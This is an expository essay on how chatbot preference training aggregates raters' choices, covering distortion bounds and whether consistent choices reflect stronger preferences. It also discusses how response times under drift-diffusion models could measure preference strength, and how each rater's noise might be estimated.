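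Standard training can do far worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its reference model. In one of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, response C is common in the comparisons, but the reference model almost never produces it. Suppose s is 0.1, and 9,997 people out of 10,000 have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The other three get 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Suppose also that raters compare A and B with C 10,000 times as often as with each other. The majority almost never picks A or B over C, so the other three people are enough to give B a higher score than A. The chatbot can't switch to C without drifting too far from the reference model, so training favours B over A, although A's average utility is over 300 times higher.

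Distortion of this kind can grow exponentially in 1/s, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it has no bound if the developer can choose which responses to pair. Their example of unbounded distortion requires a huge mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference model writes, and they leave open what happens when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, who call RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in their subtitle, re-examine the exponential result for training that clips rewards at a maximum.

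Gölz and colleagues also consider Nash learning's guarantee reasonable. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, the distortion is at most 2.34. The bound depends on which responses are included. If the worst response recommends a lethal dose and people pick it once in a million times, the bound rises to 6.9. It also assumes that everyone has the same noise scale, so it doesn't cover Hana and Lev, who cared equally but differed in how consistently they chose.

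Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case, especially among people who agree. Brodkey and colleagues adapt Nash learning to give different groups of users different mixes of responses. They prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the chatbot is free to give. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. They used the ratings as utilities, which assumes that a point on the rating scale is worth the same to every coffee drinker.

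## Whether consistent choices show that a rater cares more

People who care about a question may think harder about it and answer more consistently, but people also differ in consistency because of education, age, skill and habit. If caring were the main reason raters differ, consistency would be a fair stand-in for the utility gap, and the extra influence that pooled training gives to consistent raters would mostly go to people with more at stake. The same person does usually choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger. However, someone's choices may be no more consistent when she has twice as much at stake.

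### Four things that are easy to confuse

*Strength of preference* is the utility gap, d. *Repeat consistency* is how often a rater repeats her choice when she sees the same comparison again. *Stated confidence* is how sure she says she is, and *agreement* is how often other raters choose as she does. A mother choosing between two treatments for her child may have a lot at stake and still change her mind every day. A man who always picks the version of a text without a double space is consistent and confident, and nearly everyone agrees with him, but he hardly cares.

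Raters can also be consistent without agreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. But agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Raters may disagree partly because they understand the question differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be very consistent while answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

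Rating forms often mix strength of preference with confidence. A rater who clicks "much better" may mean that the difference matters a lot, or only that she is sure there is one.

### Larger gaps and steadier choices

To test whether larger gaps make choices more consistent, an experimenter has to know how large the gaps are. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) controlled the gaps by paying people according to the length of the line they chose, so choosing the shorter line was an error. Participants compared 60 pairs of lines that differed by 1 to 40 pixels, and could see only one line at a time. Errors became gradually rarer as the difference grew, and the Gumbel noise of the logit model fitted them better than normal noise did.

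Economists see much the same pattern with options that have no measurable length. In a 1951 study, Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same gambles many times and found that they accepted more often as the prize rose. People can also say directly what a gamble is worth to them. If someone says that an even chance of winning $30 is worth $12 to her, and her preferences are stable, she should usually choose a sure $14 over the gamble, and a sure $20 even more reliably.

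O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, built this prediction into a model in which choices and valuations each have their own noise. They tested it on 424 experiments in which the same people had both chosen and stated valuations. The share of people choosing the safer option was usually compatible with stable preferences. But when they used each person's own valuation and assumed normal noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups of data. The deviations had no consistent direction overall. So a stated valuation is an imperfect measure of the gap behind a choice, even for one person.

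A little evidence also comes from chatbot raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
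| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between the first two rows is in the expected direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance in such a small sample. The comparison also pools different raters, and those who often click "much better" may simply be more consistent. The overall rate is easier to interpret. If a rater picks her preferred response with probability p each time, independently, her two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% corresponds to a p of 80%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a tie on the second occasion counted as a mismatch. These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they probably had more reason to care than most paid raters do.

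### Raising the stakes

Duffy and Smith also varied the payment for choosing the longer line. Each extra pixel was worth 5 cents in half the trials and 10 cents in the other half, so the same pair of lines had twice as much money at stake at the higher rate. If the noise scale had stayed the same in money terms, decisiveness would have doubled, and people who got a pair right 75% of the time at the lower rate would have got it right 90% of the time at the higher one. People took longer and looked at the lines more often when the pay was higher, but they chose the longer line no more often.

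This is what we should expect if the noise comes from misjudging the options. Let q be how much longer one line is, e the error in judging the difference, and w the value of a pixel to the person choosing. She picks the longer line when

w · (q + e) > 0

If a rater cares twice as much, both her utility gap, w · q, and her noise scale, w times the spread of e, double, so she chooses just as consistently as before. Her consistency therefore shows how clearly she can see the difference, but not how much it matters to her. For example, a rater who has trouble judging which of two explanations is clearer would be just as inconsistent if she needed the explanation for an exam as if she were only mildly curious.

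Raising the pay a hundredfold, rather than doubling it, still did not significantly change how often students were wrong in five of the six tasks in *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023). The 1,236 students, in Nairobi, solved reasoning problems with known answers, such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. The maximum bonus was either $1.30 or $130, which was more than a typical student's monthly income. The larger bonus made students spend about 40% more time on the problems. Sixty-eight experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that it would improve performance by about 25%. The students also reported almost the same confidence at every level of pay.

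That is strong evidence that effort does not correct certain mistakes, but weaker evidence about choice noise. Someone who always ignores how rare cancer is will give the same wrong answer every time, so she is biased but perfectly consistent. Enke and colleagues also note that higher stakes often change behaviour in games and in choices that depend on preferences.

Higher pay seems to reduce noise only when effort helps. Duffy and Smith cite three studies in which people judged shapes or dots that they could count, and higher pay made them more accurate in all three. In another study, the dots disappeared too quickly to count, and pay made little difference. Checking a citation in a chatbot's answer is like counting dots, because a rater who cares can look it up. Deciding which of two condolence messages sounds kinder may be more like judging dots that disappear too quickly to count.

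### The price of attention

Limited attention is the best theoretical reason to expect that caring makes people consistent. Xing borrows a formula from *rational inattention*, a theory in which people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit of information against what they give up to get it. If we leave habits aside, the log-odds of a choice are d/κ, where κ is the utility a person gives up to obtain one unit of information, so κ serves as the noise scale. Someone with twice as much at stake finds closer attention worthwhile, and her log-odds double.

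Dividing each person's gap by κ would preserve the comparison between people if everyone gave up the same amount of utility for each unit of information. A supporter of Edgeworth could then treat the noise unit as the utility a person gives up to pay attention, and use it as a common unit. But it is hard to believe that this amount is the same for Hana and Lev, the two raters from the earlier example who cared equally. Lev was tired and reading in his second language, so he would have to give up more utility to understand the two replies as well as Hana did. The theory also predicts that doubling the pay in the line experiment would have doubled the log-odds, and it didn't. Xing uses the theory only to motivate a simpler model, in which a single parameter covers attention, effort and sharpness of perception.

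A developer also needs more labels to learn the preferences of a low-attention rater. Xing proves that when the product of a rater's attention and the utility gap is small, the number of labels needed to learn which response the rater prefers grows with the inverse square of that product. If Lev's attention is a quarter of Hana's and they care equally, a developer needs about 16 times as many of his choices to be as sure which response he prefers.

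### Skill, habits and fatigue

Raters can be consistent because they know what to look for. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled the same texts again after more practice. Experts' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.51, compared with 0.39 for non-experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The difference looks like an effect of skill, since there is no particular reason to think the experts cared more about the texts. Some of the changed labels may also have been improvements. As the paper points out, people who never changed a label could not have become more competent.

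A simple rule can make a rater even more consistent than an expert. Suppose a rater would find the shorter of two answers better by 2 if she thought carefully, but she reads inattentively, which halves the effect of that gap on her choice. She also has a habit of picking longer answers, which adds 3 to her log-odds of choosing the longer one. Those log-odds are then 3 − 0.5 · 2 = 2, so she picks the longer answer 88% of the time. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry formula can fit such a habit perfectly if attention is the same for every pair, so we can't tell from the fit that her choices mostly reflect length.

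Choices also vary with where people look. In the bar-judging experiment that Xing reanalysed, one extra second looking at a bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in accuracy. Looking longer might not cause the choice, since people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

Fatigue can make choices look either more or less reliable. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three people who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between them fell by more than 32 points on a 100-point scale over eight batches. Two of them also began giving the same label to longer runs of tweets, as if they were no longer paying attention. This habit can make a rater look more reliable, because someone who always chooses "neutral" would pass any test of repeat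 consistency without reading the tweets.

A rater may also be consistent because a chatbot is doing her work. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert and several language models divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, most of the boundaries stayed in place but many labels changed. The models' labels followed a steadier pattern from run to run. Shvets suggests that unusually stable labels could be a sign that a supposedly human dataset came from a model. One expert is weak evidence for a general test, but developers who reward consistency would give raters a reason to cheat by using a chatbot.

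Careful people sometimes hesitate because they take several things seriously. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Suppose a rater values both balance and frankness, but weighs them differently from day to day. If both came to matter ten times as much to her, the average difference in how much she values two answers would grow tenfold, but so would the daily swings in that difference, and she would waver as often as before.

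Other people may vary their answers on purpose. Duffy and Smith mention economic models in which people like to randomise between options, so their choices would be noisy even if they paid full attention.

### Who chooses consistently

Differences in how consistently people choose matter more if they are related to other differences between people. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large Dutch experiment in which consistency was related to wealth. According to the 2013 working paper, 1,182 adults each made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, one of which would be chosen at random to pay out. The number of points that each account could hold changed from one decision to the next.

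Each person's score measured how well her choices fitted together, not whether she repeated them. If she chose division A when B was cheaper, and later chose B when A was cheaper, no stable preference can explain both choices. A score of 1 means there were no such contradictions. The average was 0.88, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and people with less education scored 2.6 points lower than people with more. Older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger people, and women 2.4 points lower than men.

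A score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, after accounting for income and education. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability, but they warn that a simple rule can produce a perfect score. Someone who puts every point in the first account never contradicts herself, although she often ends up with the worse deal. Only 29 people did something like this.

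Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, studied noise more directly. Earlier researchers had found that people with lower cognitive ability avoid risk more, and Andersson and colleagues suspected that these people were only making more mistakes. They gave a large sample of Danish adults two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In the first list, a person who cares only about the average payout should choose the safer gamble twice. If she picks at random in 40% of the choices, she will choose it 3.2 times on average and look more cautious than she is. They designed the second list so that mistakes would tend to make a moderately cautious person look bolder instead.

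As Andersson and colleagues expected, people who did better on a 20-question puzzle test looked less cautious in the first list and more cautious in the second. When the researchers let noise differ between people, cognitive ability was no longer significantly related to caution, but it was still related to noise. People who solved ten more puzzles had a noise parameter about 0.09 lower, compared with an average of about 0.23. People who were thirty years older had one higher by about the same amount. If two people had identical preferences but one's noise was 0.045 below average and the other's 0.045 above, the first would be about 1.5 times as decisive as the second.

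The proof that choices reveal only d/s applies to both studies, so they cannot rule out that people who are good at puzzles choose more consistently because they care more about winning the money. Ability is a much more natural explanation, because the Dutch results would otherwise mean that rich people care more than poor people about the same few euros. Most economists assume the opposite, and in Argenziano and Gilboa's example it is a starving person who notices ten cents' worth of bread. If ability is the explanation, measuring everyone's preferences in units of their own noise gives more weight to people who are younger, richer and better educated, even when they have no more at stake.

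The pattern might be weaker among people who rate chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency among 100 people who rated how harmful requests were. But they could not rule out small effects, and the differences in the Dutch study were fairly small too. Rating harm also depends less on arithmetic than choosing between gambles does.

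### Raters without an opinion

The best case for treating consistency as a sign of caring comes from political surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same policy questions again, their answers often had little relation to their earlier ones. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were answering anyway. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Jon Krosnick, who studies political attitudes, later found that people's views were more stable on issues they called personally important. This makes sense, because someone who cares about an issue is likely to think about it and settle on a view.

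The noise unit gives the right answer for non-attitudes if raters with no opinion choose at random. Such a rater's utility gap and decisiveness are both zero, and in pooled training her choices cancel out on average. But if she falls back on a habit, such as always picking the longer answer, her choices count fully in every comparison even though she does not care which answer wins.

Some chatbot ratings look like non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, for cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange more than once. One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They based these classifications partly on content, reasoning that a routine greeting gives people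 little to have an opinion about. These figures cover only large inconsistencies, so we can't use them to estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes.

People who probably care a great deal can also be inconsistent. In the PluriHarms dataset of harm ratings, one person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request with much the same meaning but more technical wording. This person probably wasn't indifferent to reactor accidents. The danger in the second request may have been harder to see. This is Xing's case of a comparison that is hard because the important difference is hidden.

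Krosnick's finding may also depend on the kind of question. People have years to form a view about taxes or abortion, and hear others argue about them. A rater may have a minute to compare two answers about tenancy law and never think about the subject again. Caring about the result gives her a reason to be careful without giving her the settled opinion that makes survey answers stable.

### From one person to several

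If one person chooses more consistently between A and B than between C and D, and the two comparisons are equally easy to judge, a reasonable explanation is that the utility gap between A and B is larger for that person. If Hana chooses more consistently than Lev, it is less safe to infer that she cares more, because their choice noise may differ too.

How strongly consistent choices suggest that a rater cares more depends on whether utility gaps or noise scales vary more from person to person. Suppose Hana is four times as decisive as Lev, meaning that her ratio of utility gap to noise scale is four times his. Suppose gaps and noise scales vary independently among raters and both follow lognormal distributions. If the two are equally spread out on a logarithmic scale, our best guess is that Hana cares twice as much as Lev. That rises to about three times as much if gaps are spread twice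 as widely as noise scales, and falls to about 1.3 times if they are spread half as widely.

So consistency is some evidence that a rater cares more, but attributing all of it to caring exaggerates the difference between raters. The exaggeration could be large, since people judging the same bars differed sixfold in noise. It is larger still if people who care more also have noisier opinions, as when the noise comes from misjudging something that matters to them.

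These errors don't average out across thousands of raters if consistent and inconsistent people want different things, as they did in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on a 0-to-100 scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

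Perhaps the stricter raters care more about harm and therefore judge it more carefully. The scale may also explain part of the difference. Someone who rates every dangerous request between 90 and 100 cannot give two of them scores 15 points apart, the threshold for inconsistency, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Under either explanation, if the same people compared responses in pairs and the stricter ones were again more consistent, training on their pooled comparisons would give the stricter raters more influence and make the chatbot more cautious.

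## Response times as a second measure of preference strength

If a developer stores only choices, a rater who picks a response at once leaves the same record as one who picks it after a minute's thought. The software could easily store how long each choice took as well. Psychologists have known for decades that people usually answer faster when the difference between two options is larger, whether they are comparing numbers or choosing a favourite colour. Choices alone reveal only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise. Adding response times makes it possible to separate the two, but only if people are alike in certain other ways.

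### The drift-diffusion model

The standard account of how long choices take is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It treats a choice between responses A and B as a running total of evidence:

1. The total starts at zero.
2. Evidence arrives continuously. On average, the total rises by v per unit of time, and random noise pushes it up and down along the way. The drift v is the rater's utility gap, which is positive if she prefers A.
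3. When the total reaches b, she picks A, and when it reaches −b, she picks B. The time this takes is her response time.

The boundary b represents the rater's caution. A rater with a larger b waits for more evidence, so she takes longer and picks the worse response less often.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, apply this model to chatbot raters. The probability of picking A is

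P = σ(2bv)

where σ is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/(2b), so doubling a rater's caution changes her choices exactly as doubling her utility gap would.

Response time supplies a second equation. The total rises at an average rate of v, so when she stops, its expected value is v times her average response time, m. But it always stops at b or −b, so its expected value is also b · P − b · (1 − P). Therefore

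v · m = b · (2P − 1)

Suppose Greta and Sam each pick A 88% of the time, but Greta takes 46 seconds on average and Sam takes 11. Their choice rate implies bv = 1 for both. If we measure time in minutes, the second equation gives b/v = 1 for Greta and b/v = 0.25 for Sam. Greta therefore has a utility gap of 1 and a boundary of 1, while Sam has a gap of 2 and a boundary of 0.5. Sam cares twice as much but is half as cautious, so he picks A as often as Greta does.

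### Preferences without an assumed noise distribution

The drift-diffusion model makes strong assumptions. For one person and one pair of options, it predicts that mistakes take exactly as long as correct choices, but experimenters often find that mistakes are slower. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) make much weaker assumptions. They suppose that a person's utility gap varies from moment to moment and that she answers faster when the gap is larger. They don't assume a particular shape for the noise or for the curve that links gaps to response times.

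Without an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, choices don't even reveal which option a person prefers on average. The working paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), gives the example of someone choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. Her attitude to risk varies, and she takes the sure payment 60% of the time. But she never favours the sure payment by much and sometimes favours the gamble by a lot, so on average the gamble is slightly better for her.

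Response times can reveal this kind of asymmetry because large momentary gaps produce fast choices. Suppose we count how often she has picked each of x and y within 5 seconds, within 10 seconds, and so on. If x is ahead at every cut-off, gaps above any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average gap must then favour x, whatever the shape of the noise. In the gambling example, the gamble leads among the fastest choices but the sure payment leads overall, so the test is inconclusive, whereas an economist who assumed symmetric noise would reach the wrong conclusion.

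If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank gaps between different pairs. Suppose someone picks z over x 75% of the time and z over y 75% of the time. A logit model with one noise scale would assign x and y the same utility. For each pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find the time by which a fraction (1 − P)/P of her choices of z had occurred, where P is the probability that she picks z. Here that fraction is one third. They prove that this is how long she takes when the momentary gap is twice the average gap. If that time is 8 seconds against x and 5 seconds against y, the gap between z and y is larger, so she prefers x to y.

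Response times partly solve the problem of a rater whose noise differs from pair to pair, such as the one who compared pancake recipes and explanations of tenancy law. But this requires that she always take the same time to choose when the gap in utility is the same. The legal explanations would take longer to read, so her slower answers might not mean a smaller gap.

### Averaging raters who answer once

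Greta's and Sam's utility gaps can be worked out because each of them judged the same pair many times. In most preference datasets, raters are anonymous and judge each pair once. Echenique and colleagues prove that response times still reveal the *average* utility gap if everyone has the same boundary.

If the boundary b is known, the method weights each answer by its response time, makes the weight positive for A and negative for B, and averages the results. For fast answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time. With a boundary of 1 and time in minutes, the weight is 4 for an answer after 12 seconds, about 1 after 30 seconds, and 0.16 after a minute.

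The weights undo saturation. A rater's choices, counted as +1 for A and −1 for B, average tanh(bv), which levels off at 1 however strongly she prefers A. Echenique and colleagues chose weights that average v/tanh(bv). In this model, choice and response time are independent for a given rater and pair, so the average of choice times weight is the product of the two averages, which is exactly v. The estimate is therefore unbiased however utility gaps vary across the population, and they prove that no other smooth weighting has this property.

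Response times distinguish Northtown from Southtown, the two imaginary towns with identical pooled win rates. Response A is better for Northtown and response B for Southtown. Everyone has a noise scale of 1, and so a boundary of 0.5. The quarter of residents in each town with strong preferences take about 9 seconds to choose on average, and the rest take about 15. The weighted average is 0.27 in Northtown and −0.27 in Southtown, so a developer could pick the better response for each town without knowing who made any of the choices.

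The boundary usually has to be estimated too. A very fast answer is mostly a lucky run of noise, and how often such runs occur depends much more on the distance to the boundary than on the drift. Echenique and colleagues therefore average exp(−λt) over all answers, with a large λ so that only the fastest ones matter. If L(λ) is this average, −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b as λ grows, but slowly. Most of the error comes from a constant in log L(λ), which they remove by taking the difference between two values:

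estimated b = (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

For raters with a boundary of 1 and no preference, the first formula gives 0.83 at λ = 8, while the corrected one gives 1.00.

They tested the method on simulated raters with a boundary of 1.25 and an average utility gap of 0.25, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 answers. The error kept shrinking as the data grew, and it was only moderately larger when the boundary had to be estimated. A Bradley–Terry fit stopped improving, even with the true boundary. For example, when gaps are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, saturation keeps its estimate of the average gap at about 0.22 instead of 0.25, however much data it gets. The results were similar when responses had four features and preferences over them followed any of four distributions. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they don't test whether real raters obey the model or share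 one boundary, because the simulated raters were all built to do both.

Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 choices that 98 people made between $10 after a delay of up to a year and a smaller sum today. Each choice had two features, the difference in money and the difference in delay. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person and averaged the 98 fits. They then tried to recover the direction of that average from randomly drawn choices, ignoring who had made them. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average, where 1 is a perfect match. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The errors were about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees, respectively.

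Response times helped to predict the average of these people's preferences, even though the drift-diffusion model describes these people only roughly. But each person's fit measured her preferences in units of her own choice noise, so the average gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not they care more. Echenique and colleagues say that the experiment is "not an identification claim".

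### Cautious and hasty raters

Echenique and colleagues describe the average drift as a utilitarian objective. If all their assumptions hold, a developer with enough data would choose the response with the highest average utility, and distortion would fall to 1, meaning that nothing is lost. But they also say that giving everyone the same boundary amounts to giving them the same temperature, or noise scale. This rules out Hana and Lev, who care equally but have noise scales of 0.5 and 2, because their boundaries would have to be 1 and 0.25.

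An appendix to the paper considers people with different boundaries. If each person answers only once, a developer can't learn each person's boundary. The estimate settles on the lowest boundary in the population, because the hastiest people give most of the very fast answers. Echenique and colleagues note that this does little harm if all the boundaries are close together. If boundaries differ between observable groups, such as people using different interfaces, a developer can estimate one for each group.

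The error can be large when boundaries are not close together. Suppose half the raters prefer A by a utility gap of 1 and have a boundary of 1, while the other half prefer B by the same gap and have a boundary of 0.5. The true average gap is zero. Choices alone favour A, the cautious half's preference, with a pooled win rate of 57.5%. With enough data, the response-time method uses a boundary of 0.5 for everybody. It measures the hasty half correctly, at −1, but treats the cautious half's slow answers as near-indifference and gives them an average of only about 0.12. The overall estimate of −0.44 favours B, and this bias towards hasty raters is larger than the bias towards cautious raters from choices alone.

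Other methods make similar assumptions. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, presents a method that converges quickly but assumes the boundary is already known. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) assumes a single reward function for all raters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) allows for several types of rater but fixes everyone's boundary at 1/2.

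### The noise inside the evidence

A developer who recorded many answers from each rater could estimate everyone's boundary separately, as with Greta and Sam. That still would not show who cares more, because the model contains another quantity that may differ between people. The evidence itself is noisy, and Echenique and colleagues set the size of that noise to 1 for everybody. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) keeps it as a separate parameter. If we call its standard deviation c, the choice rate becomes

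P = σ(2bv/c²)

If we multiply v, b and c by the same number, every path of the running total is stretched by that number, and so is the distance to the boundary. Each path therefore reaches the same boundary at the same moment as before. Neither the choices nor the response times change, so together they reveal only v/c and b/c. Sam's record, for example, has at least two explanations:

| | Gap v | Boundary b | Evidence noise c | Picks A | Average time |
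|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 46 seconds |
| Sam, if he cares more | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 11 seconds |
| Sam, if he sees the difference more clearly | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 88% | 11 seconds |

In the last row, Sam cares exactly as much as Greta.

Response times still remove part of the problem. If Lev is less decisive than Hana only because he rushes, his estimated gap equals hers once we allow for his boundary. If he has the same boundary but his evidence is twice as noisy, perhaps because he is reading in his second language, his estimated gap is half of hers. In units of choice noise, it would be a quarter of hers. Someone who wanted a noise unit on ethical grounds might reasonably prefer evidence noise, since it doesn't depend on how patient a person is. But they would need a separate argument that equal amounts of evidence noise represent equal amounts of good.

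A rater may also be cautious because she cares more about the choice. Having more at stake gives her a reason to wait for more evidence, which raises b. If she takes 40% longer, as Enke and colleagues' students did for higher pay, and her choice rate stays the same, her estimated gap under the two equations falls by about 15%. Having more at stake would then make her appear to care less. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention that economists find the usual pattern paradoxical for a related reason, because people spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them. They explain that it takes longer to discover that two options are about equally good than to recognise a clear preference. That explains why one person answers faster when the gap is larger, but it gives no reason to think that the faster of two people cares more.

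### Tests on surveys and preference data

In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) compare preference strength between groups of people. They define x's lead in a group at each moment as the share that has already picked x minus the share that has already picked y. They prove that if x's lead in one group is at least as large as in the other at every moment, the first group has the larger average utility gap. They assume that the same curve links utility gaps to response times for everyone, and they acknowledge that the comparison needs a common unit of utility.

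They first checked the method on questions with predictable answers, in a survey of 1,102 people in the United Kingdom. When two lines differed in length by 2%, 49% of people picked the longer one, and the method found no preference. When the lines differed by 4% to 10%, it found a clear preference for the longer one. It ranked most of these differences in the right order, although it couldn't separate neighbouring ones, such as 4% and 6%. In another question, they described the same road safety policies to one randomly chosen group in terms of deaths and to another in terms of lives saved. The method correctly found that the first group favoured the more expensive policy more strongly.

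These are good tests of whether response times track strength of preference, but they don't compare groups that differ in speed for other reasons. The same people judged all the lines, and random assignment made the two policy groups about equally fast on average. Suppose that 80% of people in two groups pick x, but everyone in one group takes twice as long over every answer. Until the slower group finishes, x always has a larger lead in the faster group, so by this method the faster group's preference would count as stronger. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani recommend adjusting the times when groups differ in a trait known to affect speed, such as age. They did not do this in their second survey, where the method contradicted significant differences in people's answers on almost 40% of 22 political and social questions. They attribute some of these cases to people giving socially acceptable answers,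 which is plausible, but differences in speed could have the same effect.

Reading time is a more serious problem for chatbot comparisons, because a rater must read two responses before comparing them. With a boundary of 1 and no preference, adding 6 seconds of reading to every answer raises the estimated boundary at λ = 8 from 1.00 to 1.60, and the error grows with λ. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by comparing three values of λ instead of two, which recovers both the boundary and the delay if the delay is the same for everyone. They leave to future work the case where the delay varies between people or answers. For long responses, they suggest adding length as a feature that affects the drift, but this would change how likely each response is to win, while reading time only delays the choice.

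Accidental clicks can also distort the boundary estimate, because it depends on the fastest answers, which are the most likely to come from people who weren't paying attention. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani discard answers given in under a second and then leave the fastest 5% out of their tests.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using only the order of a rater's response times. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. If a rater has made only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match Bradley–Terry. A method that converted times directly into utility gaps did worse than ignoring times, because it treated slow raters as indifferent.

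The results on real preference data were much less encouraging. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times, according to Echenique and colleagues, but Kaufmann and colleagues found them in MultiPref, which contains comparisons of chatbot responses by 227 crowdworkers. Training on these times performed poorly. The recorded times included not just the choice but also rating the strength of each preference, sorting it into categories and writing a justification. A dataset that timed only the choice might give a better result.

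Two other signals in the same dataset did better. Ranking comparisons by how many of four workers agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using workers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement is therefore useful for predicting which response people will prefer, but not for measuring how much they care.

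Even with clean response times, ranking each rater's answers by speed separately would not put different raters on a common scale. This method keeps slow readers from looking indifferent because it never compares one person's times with another's. But each rater's fastest answer ranks first on her own list, whether she cares a great deal about the subject or hardly at all.

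## Estimating each rater's noise, or choosing another unit

If differences in noise distort pooled scores, a developer could try to estimate each rater's noise and correct for it. Statisticians have models for this, which they mostly use to find careless workers. But these models assume that all raters want the same thing. When raters want different things, the correction can give hesitant people less influence than ordinary pooling would. The alternative is to measure preferences in another unit, such as money, but using any such unit means assuming that something is worth the same to everyone.

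### One reward function, many noise scales

Suppose all raters share one reward function r and differ only in how noisy they are. Rater i then picks A over B with probability

P = σ((r(A) − r(B))/sᵢ)

Papers usually write 1/sᵢ as β and call it competence, rationality or trust. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from 1 for a good worker to −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse item, with 0 for someone who clicks at random.

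As with a single rater, a convention has to fix the overall scale. Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards so that their root-mean-square is 1. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) instead set the largest trust value to 1 in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, a paper on training simulated robots from several experts' comparisons.

Because the raters share a reward function, only one scale has to be set by convention for the whole group. Suppose Mira and Tom judge which of two photographs shows the older person. On one pair, Mira picks the same photograph 88% of the time and Tom 73%, which are log-odds of 2 and 1. On another pair, their log-odds are 3 and 1.5. If the reward gap in each pair is the same for both of them, Tom's noise scale must be twice Mira's. Hosseini and colleagues prove that choice probabilities determine all the raters' relative noise in this way if chains of comparisons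 connect all the options and chains of shared comparisons connect all the raters.

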